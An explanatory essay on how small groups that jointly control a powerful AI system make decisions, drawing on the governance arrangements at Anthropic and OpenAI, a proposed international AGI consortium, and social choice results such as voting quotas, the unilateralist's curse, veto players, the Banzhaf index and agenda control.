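# Group decision-making among those who jointly control a powerful AI system

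## Who shares control of a powerful AI system, and what they have to decide

A controlling group is a small set of members, which may be people, companies or states, who together have authority over one AI system. It could be the co-founders of an AI company, a board of directors or a consortium of governments. The members decide, among other things, which tests the system must pass, which rules of conduct its developers train into it, who may use it and who receives the income from it. When they disagree, the result depends partly on their procedure, the rule that turns the members' views into one decision. Two fields deal with such procedures. Social choice theory studies ways to combine individual preferences into a collective choice, and game theory studies how people act when each person's result depends on what the others do.

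When a company finishes training a new model, some members of its controlling group may want to release it to the public, others to restrict it to a few vetted customers, and the rest to withhold it until the company has run more tests. Roberto Tallarita, who teaches at Harvard Law School, described a similar dispute when Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, sold shares to the public in November 2026. In HeadTopics' *Anthropic says it will put humanity first. Will its IPO change that?* (2026), a rewrite of a story by the US broadcaster NPR, he imagines a fight over whether a very advanced model is safe enough to release or should wait a couple of months for further tests.

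Suppose the group has three members, A, B and C, who order the options from best to worst as follows.

| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | release | restrict | withhold |
| B | restrict | withhold | release |
| C | withhold | restrict | release |

Each row ranks the options by preference but does not show how strong the preferences are. For example, A may find restriction almost as good as release, or barely better than withholding.

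The quota is the number or share of votes needed to pass a decision. With a quota of two out of three, restriction defeats release with the votes of B and C, and defeats withholding with the votes of A and B. With a quota of three, any member can block a change, and the group may end up with the default, which is whatever happens if it reaches no decision. If the model stays on the company's servers by default, C can get C's favorite outcome by refusing to agree. If the chief executive releases it on a fixed date by default, A can get A's favorite the same way. When members have unequal votes, a proposal passes if its supporters' votes add up to at least the quota.

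An outcome is Pareto-efficient if no change could help one member without harming another. Leaving the model untested on a server would probably fail that standard, because all three members would gain if outside evaluators examined it in the meantime. A wants evidence that could justify a release, and B and C want to know the dangers. But efficiency cannot settle the original dispute. Release, restriction and withholding are each some member's first choice, so moving away from any of them would harm that member.

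### Anthropic: seven founders and a trust

Anthropic sets out the terms of its arrangement in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed with the US Securities and Exchange Commission on 26 October 2026. Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against a stated public purpose and the interests of people the company affects. Two separate bodies hold most of the formal power over who runs the company.

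Anthropic's seven co-founders are the initial members of the Founder LLC, which holds a single "Class F" share. This share carries 50.1% of the voting power on matters that go to stockholders generally, including the election of some directors, but gives no claim on profits. Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO* reports that each continuing founder has one vote in the LLC. Libnanews' *Anthropic*, citing the final prospectus, reports that a majority normally decides how to vote the share, though some decisions need a higher threshold. While all seven remain, any four can therefore carry an ordinary shareholder vote.

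The founders also have a written default for when they reach no majority. Subject to a quorum, the votes of the Class F share then generally follow the split among holders of Class A shares, which the public can buy. The Legal 500's *The Growth Equity Docket, No. 7* (2026) describes the same rule and adds that the first draft of the prospectus had no founder share. Seven founders who all vote yes or no cannot tie, so the default matters when one abstains or leaves, or when a decision needs more than a majority. A divided group then leaves the question to outside investors, which gives the founders a reason to settle among themselves if they distrust the investors more than each other.

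The second body is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, which Anthropic intends to consist of independent trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust generally has the power to elect and remove a majority of the board, usually reported in the press as four of seven directors. *Anthropic IPO Filings Detail Governance Structure and Public Benefit Trust*, HeadTopics' rewrite of an Associated Press story, reports that the trust elects three directors directly and other shareholders, including the founders with their voting majority, elect three. The trust nominates the seventh, but nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders will probably control. *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, a post by the blogger thezvi, also calls one of the trust's seats "trickier" than the others. If these accounts are right, the trust needs some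 cooperation from the founders to fill the seat that gives it a majority.

All seven founders, together with a majority of voting shareholders, could dissolve the trust. In the NPR interview, Tallarita worried that founders and employees might ally to do so during a dispute over safety.

None of these votes is on whether to release a model. Shareholders elect directors and decide general corporate questions, while the trust acts through the directors it appoints and cannot itself dismiss the chief executive, as NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* points out. Readers of the prospectus disagree about who has the final say over a dangerous model. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, reads the filing as showing who can pause a release, and urges investors to test whether that authority would hold if the company missed a revenue target. Kevin Frazier,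 who directs a programme on AI law at the University of Texas, told the journalist Stokel-Walker (2026), in *As Anthropic Goes Public*, that he did not think he had seen an explicit mandate to defer to the board on such a question. The board does have a safety and risk committee. Its members in October 2026 were two directors, according to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?* (2026), so any disagreement between them would be a tie.

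### OpenAI: one person decides and a committee can halt

OpenAI, the developer of ChatGPT, is clearer about who makes the release decision. In October 2025 it turned its commercial operations into a public benefit corporation controlled by a non-profit, the OpenAI Foundation. The foundation holds 26% of the equity but can appoint and remove every director of the corporation. A memorandum of understanding with California's attorney general confirms this power.

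According to Stokel-Walker, an internal Safety Advisory Group assesses a new model's risks and recommends safeguards. The chief executive, Sam Altman, or someone designated in his place then decides whether the model is safe enough to release. Under the memorandum, the foundation's Safety and Security Committee can require changes to safety procedures or halt a release, even when the model meets the company's own safety thresholds.

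The chief executive and the committee have different powers over the same decision. If the committee does nothing, whether because of agreement, inattention or deadlock, the chief executive's choice stands. If the committee split evenly between restricting a model and releasing it, the model would probably be released, unless the committee's rules provide otherwise. The power to halt a release gives the committee less control than a vote among several options would, although the committee can use the threat of a halt to obtain restrictions.

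How separate the committee is from the rest of the controlling group depends on who sits on it. Many of the foundation's directors also sit on the commercial company's board. Ellen Aprill, a scholar of non-profit tax law, told Stokel-Walker that people in that position would find it hard not to be dazzled by the prospect of profit. The committee's chair, Zico Kolter, serves only on the foundation's board, which removes one source of pressure. Formal authority can also fail in a crisis. In November 2023, for example, OpenAI's board dismissed Altman, but he returned within days.

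### A proposed consortium of states

The third arrangement is so far only a proposal. The philosopher William MacAskill described an "Intelsat for AGI" in a January 2026 note for Forethought, *What an international project to develop AGI should look like*. Intelsat was the consortium through which governments jointly ran communications satellites from the 1960s. MacAskill defines AGI, or artificial general intelligence, as a system that can do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than the humans who now do them. He presents the note as work in progress and expects many of its specifics to be wrong.

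The project's nine founding members would be the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. Countries would have votes in proportion to their equity. The United States would hold 52%, and the other eight founding members would hold 15% between them. Another 10% would go to countries in good standing, chiefly those that do not train frontier models without permission. Half of that 10% would be divided equally and half by population. Further countries and companies could buy the remaining 23% in stages, though a company's equity would carry no votes. Countries with more than 1% of the investment would send representatives to a board of governors.

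Most decisions would need a simple majority of votes, which the United States could supply alone. MacAskill accepts this because he doubts that the United States would join on other terms. Some major decisions would need two-thirds of votes, including which company builds the system, what constraints to put on the "model spec" (the document that sets out how the system should behave), when to deploy the system, whether to release the model weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), whether to exclude would-be members, and whether to amend the treaty.

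MacAskill's text gives two versions of the rule for major decisions. In the main proposal, a decision needs two-thirds of the votes and the agreement of at least two-thirds of the founding members, or six of the nine. The draft treaty in the appendix omits the second condition. The United States would therefore need five other founders on its side under the main proposal, but under the draft treaty it would need only enough votes, from any members. The draft also does not make clear whether the equity that companies hold without votes counts towards the total, which affects how many partners the United States would have to find.

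In a dispute over releasing a model, the most important difference between MacAskill's scheme and OpenAI's is the default, meaning what happens when members can't agree. Deployment is a major decision in MacAskill's scheme, so if the governors split between release, restriction and withholding and no option reached two-thirds, the model would presumably stay undeployed. At OpenAI, an equally divided committee would leave the chief executive free to proceed. The same division of opinion could therefore lead to opposite results, and members who know this will argue about the default before they argue about any model.

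### How little outsiders can see

Almost all public information about these groups concerns their powers. Very little of it covers how members vote, how often they disagree or what they do when deadlocked. Aprill told Stokel-Walker that it is hard to know how well such a company governs itself because the law does not require it to publish much.

Anthropic's trust is one example. Shortly before the filing, on 7 October 2026, *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026), a pseudonymous post on the forum LessWrong, pieced together the company's structure from its certificate of incorporation. The certificate let the chief executive break ties on the board, which then had a vacant seat. The agreement that governs the trust was not public, and the trust did not have to make public filings about it. The prospectus has since disclosed a good deal more about the share classes, and some of these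 details may now be out of date. The founder share dates from the November offering, so it has hardly any voting history to examine. Even for OpenAI's 2023 crisis, which journalists and an independent review both investigated, Stokel-Walker reports that the precise dynamics remain contested.

The published rules are good evidence of who may block whom but poor evidence of how the group actually reaches decisions, since a formal majority may never use its votes if everyone already knows how the count would go. Understanding how the group decides requires theory and experiments on other small groups.

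### Facts, values and shares

Members who take opposite sides on a release may be disagreeing about different things, and a procedure that works well for one kind of disagreement can do harm in another.

Members may disagree about facts. Suppose A puts the chance that a released model will cause a serious accident at 1% and C puts it at 10%, while both would accept a risk below 3%. They have the same aims, and better evidence could bring them to agree. The suitable procedures are tests, deliberation (discussion in which members give reasons and share information before deciding) and, if doubt remains, a vote on the factual question. Such a vote can be informative because the errors of people who judge independently partly cancel out. Bargaining would be a mistake because it could produce an estimate that nobody has reason to believe, for example if C accepted a figure of 4% in return for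 a seat on a committee.

They may instead disagree about values. A and C could both put the chance of an accident at 5%, but A thinks the model's medical benefits justify that risk and C does not. Further tests would not settle this. The group needs a way of combining its members' rankings that they accept as fair, usually voting. It can also ask a mediator, a person or AI system without a vote, to draft a proposal that most members can accept. If members disagree about how the system should behave across many situations, they can build in a joint policy that follows one view in some cases and another elsewhere.

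Members may also disagree about how to divide power or benefits, such as who gets early access, who receives the revenue, and how many votes each member has. One member's gain is then often another's loss. Majority voting is risky here, since two members out of three can vote to divide everything between themselves. Bargaining works better, provided each member can refuse a bad deal. Members usually value things differently, so a state that mainly wants secure access can give up revenue to one that mainly wants the money, and both can end up better off.

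Real disputes mix the three. A member whose wealth depends on an early release has a motive to report a low estimate of the danger, perhaps without noticing it. Before the results of an evaluation arrive, a group can ask each member which results would change their position. A member who can't name any is probably defending a value or an interest. Groups can also assign the different questions to different bodies. Forethought's draft treaty does some of this. An expert committee would determine, if necessary, whether a system had reached AGI, the governors would set constraints on its conduct by a two-thirds vote, and the treaty would fix the distribution of equity in advance.

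### What is unusual about these groups

Small committees run many institutions, and much of what is known about such committees also applies to the people who jointly control a powerful AI system. But four features together make their situation unusual.

The first difference is size. One person changing their mind often changes the result in a group of seven, but almost never in a national election. Members of a small group also know one another's views and can make promises or threats about future votes, which makes strategic behaviour easier.

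Some of their decisions may also be irreversible. A company can withdraw a model that runs only on its own servers, but once it publishes the weights, others can copy them and the company cannot get the copies back. By contrast, a group that wrongly delays a release can usually correct the error the next month, although it loses income and users lose benefits. This is a reason to set a higher quota for irreversible decisions than for reversible ones, but delay can be irreversible too if a less careful rival gets ahead in the meantime.

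The system can also advise its own controllers. It could summarise evidence, forecast the effects of each option or draft compromises, and if it did this well, it could improve the group's decisions considerably. But its advice reflects how its developers trained it. If the members disagree about that training, or about whether the system is trustworthy, they cannot treat its advice as neutral. A member with private access to a more capable version would also have an advantage over the others.

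Finally, a losing member may have no higher authority to appeal to. Companies today are still subject to outside authority. Courts can enforce Anthropic's charter, and California's attorney general negotiated conditions with OpenAI. But the first project to build AGI might have no authority above it. Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) argues that the board of such a project could become a de facto world government without anyone planning it.

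If developers can make an AGI reliably follow their instructions, they have to choose a constitution or model specification for it to follow. The most obvious arrangement gives the project's governing board the final say on what unclear parts of the document mean and whether to change it. The board would then control the AGI and, by default, the later systems that the project builds. Suppose a large intelligence explosion follows, in which AI systems improve AI so quickly that the project soon has superintelligence, far beyond human ability. Unless other actors quickly checked the project, it could automate nearly the whole economy, disarm rival militaries and stop anyone else from building a comparable system. The project might still hand power back, but the board would decide whether to do so.

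Forethought stresses that the argument requires an intelligence explosion that is fast, lasts long enough and doesn't depend much on outside parties, and concedes that nobody yet knows whether any of this will happen. The conclusion fails if competitors catch up within months, or if factories and laboratories take years to make use of new ideas. The type of project also matters. A private company is the least likely candidate, because its government can monitor it and take it over by force. A single government is harder to stop, but other states could threaten war or cut off its supply of chips. A coalition of governments that included the whole semiconductor supply chain would have the least to fear from outsiders.

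The step about the board is also open to doubt because it treats the board as one actor with undivided control. Both Anthropic and OpenAI distribute authority among several bodies, and MacAskill's own proposal would divide encrypted model weights among the founding members. A board that could not reach its quota would control very little. Still, the argument matters for the choice of procedure even if it is unlikely to be right, given what would be at stake if it were. It also exposes a trade-off in Forethought's recommendations. The note favours a coalition of democracies because the other governments can resist one that turns authoritarian. But by its own reasoning, a coalition is also the project that outsiders would find hardest to restrain, so the main safeguard would have to be the rules by which members restrain one another.

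Two of those rules concern votes. Forethought would weight them, because with one vote per country, about a hundred smaller states would each have at least a hundred times as much voting power per person as the United States. It would also fix the weights, because a country might use advanced technology to multiply its population, perhaps with digital citizens, and outvote the others. Forethought acknowledges that fixed weights could become very disproportionate as populations change, so it would make the whole arrangement temporary. MacAskill's draft treaty calls for definitive arrangements within five years of AGI or by 2045, whichever comes sooner. The draft sets no default in case the members fail to agree by then. If the interim shares continued, the members with the most votes would have the least reason to agree quickly.

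## How many members must agree

Suppose the five members of a controlling group vote yes or no on one proposal, such as releasing a model. The quota, which is the number of yes votes needed to pass the proposal, can be any number from one to five. With a quota of one, any member can release the model alone, and with a quota of five, any member can prevent the release. The usual starting point is a simple majority, which here is three.

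### What majority rule treats equally

The best-known argument for simple majority is a mathematical theorem. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that it is the only rule for choosing between two options that meets all of these conditions:

- The rule always gives exactly one result, which may be a tie.
- It is anonymous, so the result depends on how many members vote each way and not on who they are.
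- It is neutral, so if every member switched sides, the result would switch too.
- It is responsive, so if the result is a tie and one member moves towards yes, yes wins.

In the proof in *Kenneth O. May* (Hansen 2009), each vote is 1 for yes, 0 for indifference or −1 for no. If there are as many 1s as −1s, reversing every vote leaves the number of each kind of vote unchanged, so by anonymity the result must stay the same. By neutrality, the result must also reverse. Only a tie is its own reverse, so equal numbers always produce a tie. If yes votes outnumber no votes, the votes amount to a tie plus some moves towards yes, so by responsiveness yes wins. The same reasoning works for no.

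The theorem shows what a group gives up by choosing a rule other than majority rule, though it doesn't prove that majority rule is best. A quota of four out of five is not neutral. If three members vote for release and two against, the model is not released, and the result is the same if all five switch their votes. Weighted votes, like those in MacAskill's proposed consortium of states, are not anonymous. A group may have good reasons to give up either property. Neutrality is especially hard to defend when one option is irreversible and the other is to wait a month.

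Majority rule also satisfies the most members on average, since the larger side always wins. But this counts every member's satisfaction equally. If release would bring three members a small gain and two members a disaster, the three would outvote the two in favor of release.

### The cost of being overruled and the cost of agreeing

In *The Calculus of Consent*, Buchanan and Tullock (1962) approached the choice of quota from the position of one member who doesn't yet know which side of future votes they will be on. Raising the quota reduces the harm to this member from decisions that others make over the member's objection. Unanimity eliminates that harm, because the member can then block anything harmful. But a higher quota also increases the time and effort needed to reach agreement. The best quota minimizes the sum of the harm and the effort. *The Costs of Decision-Making*, a chapter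 of the same book, treats the time and effort of reaching agreement as the only rational economic reason for accepting less than unanimity.

Each additional member whose agreement is required makes a decision harder to reach, and the last one adds the most difficulty. If six of seven members must agree, the group can go ahead without one who asks for too much, but if all seven must agree, any member can block the decision and so has a reason to hold out for a concession. Some invented figures for a group of seven show how the two losses combine, measured in weeks of work.

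| Quota | Cost of being overruled | Cost of agreeing | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 10 | 2 | 12 |
| 5 | 6 | 3 | 9 |
| 6 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
| 7 | 0 | 15 | 15 |

Here the best quota is six. For a routine matter on which being overruled costs only a fifth as much, the totals would be 4, 4.2, 5.6 and 15, and a simple majority would be best. This is the main argument for having different quotas for different kinds of decision. (With three or more options, a high quota can also prevent majority cycles, in which A beats B, B beats C and C beats A.)

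The weak point in this account is the zero in the bottom row. Unanimity lets each member block actions that would harm them, but it doesn't protect them when the group fails to act, so it is only as safe as whatever happens by default when members can't agree. If a deployed system starts to malfunction and one member refuses to shut it down, the others suffer the consequences just as if the group had outvoted them.

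One way to make agreement easier to reach is to lower the quota as time passes. The original Intelsat did this, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). The United States began with about 60% of the votes, but fourteen kinds of important decision needed its votes plus another 12.5%, so at least some European members had to agree. If the members had not agreed after 60 days, the extra requirement fell to 8.5% for decisions on satellites, budgets, contracts and launches. Canada, Australia and Japan together had exactly 8.5%, so the Europeans could delay such a decision but not block it indefinitely. In practice the members made most decisions unanimously. A controlling group could use this rule for budgets, but it would suit a release decision poorly, because the members who favour release could wait for the quota to drop.

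### Mistakes in both directions

Members who want the same thing can still misjudge a proposal. Suppose each of five members has an independent 10% chance of being wrong about it. The group will adopt a harmful proposal if enough members wrongly favour it to meet the quota. With a quota of one, the chance of this is 1 − 0.9⁵, or 41%. The group can also make the opposite mistake and block a proposal it should adopt.

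| Quota out of five | Chance of adopting a harmful proposal | Chance of blocking a beneficial one |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 41% | 0.001% |
| 2 | 8.1% | 0.046% |
| 3 | 0.9% | 0.9% |
| 4 | 0.046% | 8.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 41% |

The columns mirror each other, so a higher quota means fewer wrongful releases but more wrongful delays. If harmful and beneficial proposals are equally common and both mistakes are equally bad, three is the best quota. Each vote by which one side leads multiplies the odds that it is right by nine, because a member is nine times as likely to be right as wrong. When the group splits three to two, the odds in the majority's favour are nine to one, so three votes for release are enough unless a wrongful release is more than nine times as bad as a wrongful delay. When the group splits four to one, the odds are 729 to one, so it makes sense to insist on a fifth vote only if a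 wrongful release is more than 729 times as bad.

Publishing the weights of a model that might help someone build a biological weapon could pass even that test, though most releases probably would not. The calculation depends heavily on the members judging independently. If all five rely on the same flawed evaluation, they may make the same mistakes, and if their errors always coincide, the group adopts a harmful proposal 10% of the time whatever its quota. A second evaluation may then help more than a higher quota. The quota itself may also change how members vote, as a requirement for unanimity can with jurors.

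### The unilateralist's curse

A quota of one, which lets any member act alone, produces what Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016) call the unilateralist's curse in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*. Even if every member wants to act only when it would serve the common good, the most optimistic member decides for everyone. The more members there are, the more likely it is that at least one is too optimistic.

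In their model, an action has a true value V, which nobody knows. Each agent's estimate is V plus a random error, and the agent acts if the estimate is above zero. If F(x) is the probability that an error is no larger than x, then an agent wrongly favours a harmful action with probability p = 1 − F(−V), and at least one of N agents does so with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If the errors follow a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1 and the true value is −1, a single agent acts wrongly about 16% of the time. The chance that at least one agent acts rises to about 50% with four agents and 58% with five. Although no agent is selfish or biased, the group is biased towards acting because a single estimate above zero is enough for the action to happen.

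Bostrom and colleagues give the example of Thomas Austin, a landowner who brought a dozen or two European rabbits to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done so, but it took only one who thought it harmless, and the rabbits went on to destroy large areas of farmland. A controlling group can face the same problem however many members its rules require to agree. If every member has a usable copy of the weights, any one of them can publish the weights without the others' agreement.

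Agents can partly correct for the curse without talking to each other. An agent's decision matters only if everyone else has declined to act, and in that case the agent's estimate is probably too high. The agent should therefore estimate the action's value on the assumption that all the others rejected it. If the true value is drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, each of two agents should act only on an estimate above 0.54, and each of four only on an estimate above 1. *Rational Unilateralists Aren't So Cursed*, a post on LessWrong, makes the related point that the curse is not inherent to all agents. But these corrections require each agent to know roughly how many others there are and how they reason, and people can rarely measure the value of a real action this precisely.

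A majority vote is easier, and because it in effect uses the median estimate, one wild error does no harm. When Bostrom and colleagues compared strategies for five agents, majority voting did nearly as well as knowing the true value. Even letting the tallest agent decide would remove the bias, because height is unrelated to optimism, but the group would have no protection against that person's errors.

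One objection is that much progress has come from people who acted against the consensus. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, a secret US history of the Vietnam War, although most of his colleagues with access to them would presumably have voted against it. Bostrom and colleagues reply that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than their failures. They also accept that the curse may have done good in the past by offsetting too much deference to authority. They don't establish how large the problem is, and it probably varies a great deal from group to group. For instance, if members already hesitate to contradict a powerful chief executive, making it harder to act alone could make matters worse.

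### Starting a system and stopping it

The curse is reversed when every member must agree, because the most pessimistic member then decides and the group does too little. So a group that fears a dangerous system has reason to make the system hard to start and easy to stop, provided that stopping it by mistake would do little harm.

The quotas for starting and stopping the system should add up to at least one more than the number of members. Suppose a group of five needs four votes to start the system and two to stop it. If at least four members want it to run, at most one wants it stopped, so it runs. If three or fewer want it to run, the others can stop it. The result depends only on the members' views. If starting took only three votes, a group split three to two in favor of running the system could start it, stop it and start it again without anyone changing their mind. If starting took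 four votes and stopping took three, the same split would leave the system in whatever state it was already in. A higher sum makes the current state harder to change, whether or not it is the safe one.

MacAskill's proposal for Forethought physically separates the two powers. The leaders of all nine founding members would have access to kill switches for the project's data centres, but unlocking the encrypted weights would take two-thirds of the founders, or six. This is meant to stop the United States from seizing the data centres once they hold an AGI.

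If one founder could use a switch alone, false alarms would be a serious problem. If each of nine founders had an independent 10% chance of wrongly concluding that the project must stop, there would be a 61% chance that at least one would stop it. Requiring two founders to act together would reduce that chance to 23%, and requiring three would reduce it to 5%. If restarting the data centres took six founders, one determined opponent could also stop them again every time. Requiring four founders to agree to a stop would avoid this, since six founders in favour of restarting would leave only three opponents, but it would be a weak defence against a sudden seizure. It might be better to let one or two founders impose a short pause and to require four to extend it.

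If any member can switch off the system alone, that member can demand concessions for leaving it on once hospitals or armed forces depend on it. This is the same hold-out problem that a unanimity rule creates, because the system runs only as long as every member agrees.

### How a veto protects the default

In political science, a veto player is a member whose agreement is necessary for any change. The term comes from the work of George Tsebelis, whose theory uses the veto players' positions to predict which defaults can survive.

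Suppose three members disagree about how many months of testing a model needs before release. A wants one month, B wants three and C wants six, and each prefers a period closer to their own. The default is four months. If all three must agree, the default stays, because A and B would refuse a longer period and C would refuse a shorter one. The same is true of any default between one month and six. But all three would agree to shorten a default of twelve months to six. Under majority rule, A and B could move a default of four months to three.

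A fourth veto player who wanted ten months would protect every default from one month to ten. One who wanted five months would make no difference, because A and C already block everything this member would block. The distance between the veto players' positions matters more than their number. A consortium could therefore give vetoes to several like-minded states without making agreement much harder, while a single state with unusual views could deadlock it.

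The United Nations Security Council shows how members use a veto. Each of its five permanent members, China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States, can veto any non-procedural resolution. As Bostrom and colleagues describe, the Soviet Union used its veto in the early years to keep new members out of the UN. Later the United States blocked resolutions criticising Israel, and Russia and China blocked resolutions on the war in Syria. In each case the veto preserved the existing situation. Some vetoes presumably served national interests, but others may reflect honest disagreement. In 2011, for example, the United States vetoed a resolution condemning Israeli settlements, arguing that the resolution would impede peace talks.

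A veto can force a change if the change will happen unless members vote to prevent it. In 2015 the UN Security Council agreed to lift sanctions on Iran under a rule that would bring them back after a formal complaint unless the Council voted to keep them lifted. Any permanent member could veto that vote and so restore the sanctions. A group that controls an AI system could set up permission to run a model in the same way. If the permission expires every six months, members who want to continue need enough votes to renew it, and a member with a veto can stop the model by blocking the renewal.

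### How much power a vote carries

When members have unequal votes, their shares of the vote can be a poor guide to their power. The Banzhaf index, named after the American lawyer John Banzhaf, measures power by how often a member's vote would change the result. A member's score is the fraction of all possible combinations of the other members' yes and no votes in which the proposal passes with the member's support and fails without it.

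In MacAskill's proposal, the eight founders other than the United States can vote in 256 (2⁸) different combinations. The United States holds 52% of the vote, so it determines the outcome of an ordinary decision in every one of them, and no other member's vote can change the result.

For major decisions, suppose first that only the founders vote. They hold 67% of the equity, so two-thirds of their votes is about 45%, and the United States has more than that on its own. Under the main proposal, though, it also needs at least five of the other eight founders to agree. They do so in 93 of the 256 possible combinations of their votes (56 + 28 + 8 + 1), and in those the United States is decisive. Germany is decisive only if the United States and exactly four of the remaining seven founders agree, which happens in 35 cases. If the eight smaller founders share their 15% equally, the United States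 has about 28 times as many votes as Germany but less than three times its power. The draft treaty does not require the other founders' agreement, so under it the United States would again decide everything alone.

The result is different if all equity counts. Two-thirds of the whole is 66.7%, and the United States plus five equal founders has only about 61%. The United States plus all eight has 67%, which is just enough. How much power each founder has then depends on the states that hold the other 33%. (The figures below assume that no companies do.)

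| Who votes on a major decision | United States | Each other founder | Outside states, as one bloc |
|---|---|---|---|
| Founders only | 93 of 256 (36%) | 35 of 256 (14%) | none |
| All equity counts, outside states never agree | 1 of 256 (0.4%) | 1 of 256 (0.4%) | none |
| All equity counts, outside states vote as a bloc | 94 of 512 (18%) | 36 of 512 (7%) | 92 of 512 (18%) |

If the outside states always refuse, the founders must be unanimous, so each has a veto. If the outside states vote as a single bloc, they have almost as much power as the United States, despite holding 33% of the equity to its 52%. If there are many outside states and they vote independently, some will nearly always support a proposal, and the scores return to roughly those in the top row. The rule about whose equity counts therefore matters as much as the size of the shares, and a treaty would have to settle it explicitly.

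The index gives a starker result for Anthropic. Protos also points out that four of the seven founders are enough to direct the founders' 50.1% of the votes. A founder is therefore decisive when the other six split three to three, which happens in 20 of the 64 ways those six can vote, or 31%. The holders of ordinary shares have 49.9% of the votes but score zero whenever the founders reach a majority.

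The index treats every pattern of votes as equally likely, so it reflects the voting rules better than how people actually vote. If two of the seven founders always voted together, the pair would be decisive in 63% of cases and each of the other five in 25%. If four founders agreed to vote together as a majority of the four decided, any three of them could together control the company's ordinary shareholder votes.

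Departures can also concentrate power. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic leaders to control AI lab via ‘Founder LLC’*, a founder can lose their membership for reasons that include leaving the company or selling too many shares. The special voting rights start to expire only when two or fewer founders or their successors remain. With three left, two would presumably be enough to direct the 50.1%.

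### Who chooses the quota

The members also need a rule for choosing their voting rule. In *Choosing How to Choose*, Barbera and Jackson (2000) call a quota self-stable if no alternative has enough supporters to replace it under that quota. A quota of five out of seven, for example, is self-stable unless five or more members prefer the same alternative to it.

In their model, members choose the quota before they know which proposals will come up, knowing only how likely each member is to favour change. If all are equally likely to favour it, everyone prefers simple majority, even in a very cautious group. When such a group splits, each member is more likely to be on the larger side, and so wants that side to win.

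Groups can reject majority rule when their members differ in how often they favour change. Barbera and Jackson describe a group of ten in which four members favour change 1% of the time and six favour it 99% of the time. The cautious four would like a quota of eight votes, while the eager six would like a quota of four. A majority quota of six wouldn't last, because the six could vote to lower it to four. The cautious four would then have enough votes to raise it again. Only quotas of seven and eight are self-stable, since six votes cannot change them.

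Some groups have no self-stable quota. In another of their examples, three of five members favour change half the time, the fourth 3/8 of the time and the fifth 3/16. Their preferred quotas are two, two, two, three and four. The first three members can lower a quota of three to two, but the other two can then raise it back to three. The first four can lower a quota of four to three, and all five want to change a quota of one or five.

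The remedy is a separate, higher quota for changing the rules. Barbera and Jackson prove that majority rule for ordinary decisions is always stable if changing it requires unanimity, because at least one member will object to any other quota, whether higher or lower. A two-thirds quota for changes can still fail when a large part of the group wants a lower quota for ordinary decisions.

Requiring fewer votes to change the voting rule than to make an ordinary decision is worse still. California used to require two-thirds of voters to approve certain school bonds and taxes, but a simple majority could change that requirement. In 2000, 53.4% of voters reduced it to 55%. If an AI company required five of seven directors to approve a release but let four amend its bylaws, four directors who wanted to release a model could change the rule and then approve the release.

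Anthropic's arrangement is closer to the stable pair. Four founders can decide an ordinary vote, but dissolving the trust takes all seven and a shareholder majority. The comparison is loose, because Barbera and Jackson's model gives every member one equal vote and has no second body like the trust. They also say they are studying which rules last, not which are good. Requiring unanimity for changes would also preserve a bad quota. If a group set its release quota for harmless models and then built a dangerous model, a single member who profited from early releases could block any change to the quota.

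## Voting among three or more options

When a group has more than two options, majorities can contradict each other. The result may then depend on the order of the votes, which options somebody proposed, or which members vote honestly.

One change to the release dispute is enough to cause this. Suppose C still wants to withhold the model but now ranks restriction last, because C thinks that limiting access to vetted customers would give a few companies a dangerous advantage.

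| Member | Best | Middle | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | release | restrict | withhold |
| B | restrict | withhold | release |
| C | withhold | release | restrict |

A and C now prefer release to restriction, A and B prefer restriction to withholding, and B and C prefer withholding to release. Whichever option the group chooses, two of its three members prefer the same alternative. This is a majority cycle, which the Marquis de Condorcet described in 1785. It can arise even though each member's own ranking is consistent, because a different pair of members forms each majority.

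### Control of the agenda

Committees often vote on two options at a time and put the winner up against the next one. The order of these votes, which the agenda sets, can determine the result.

| First vote | Last option | Winner if all vote honestly | Winner if all vote strategically |
|---|---|---|---|
| release or restrict | withhold | withhold | restrict |
| restrict or withhold | release | release | withhold |
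| withhold or release | restrict | restrict | release |

If the members vote honestly, the option introduced in the last round always wins, because the only option that could beat it has already lost. A chair who sets the order of the votes can therefore make any of the three options win.

Strategic voting, in which members vote against their true rankings to get a better result, changes which voting order the chair needs to get a preferred outcome. In the top row, A can see that release would beat restriction and then lose to withholding, A's least favourite option. If A votes for restriction in the first round instead, restriction wins that round and then beats withholding. The chair still has a great deal of control but must predict how the others will vote. If A is the chair and saves release for the final vote, A gets the best outcome when members vote honestly but the worst when they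 vote strategically.

The wording of questions can have the same effect as the order of votes. Suppose the group begins with a general question, and each member supports the answer that leaves their favourite option open.

- "Should anyone outside the company have access?" A and B vote yes, and release then beats restriction.
- "Should everyone have access?" B and C vote no, and restriction then beats withholding.
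- "Should the same rule apply to every customer?" A and C vote yes, which leaves release and withholding, and withholding wins.

All three questions sound like reasonable places to start, yet each leads to a different decision.

Levine and Plott (1977), in *Agenda Influence and its Implications*, studied groups that narrow down a long list of options in this way. Their paper *A Model of Agenda Influence on Committee Decisions* (1978) describes how they became interested in the subject. Both belonged to a large flying club that was about to vote on how many aircraft to own and of which types. They helped design the agenda, and the club chose the fleet they wanted. One meeting is weak evidence that the agenda decided the outcome, since the club might have chosen that fleet anyway. But their research led them to conclude that, in some range of circumstances, a person can control a group's decision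 by controlling only the agenda. They did not know how wide that range was.

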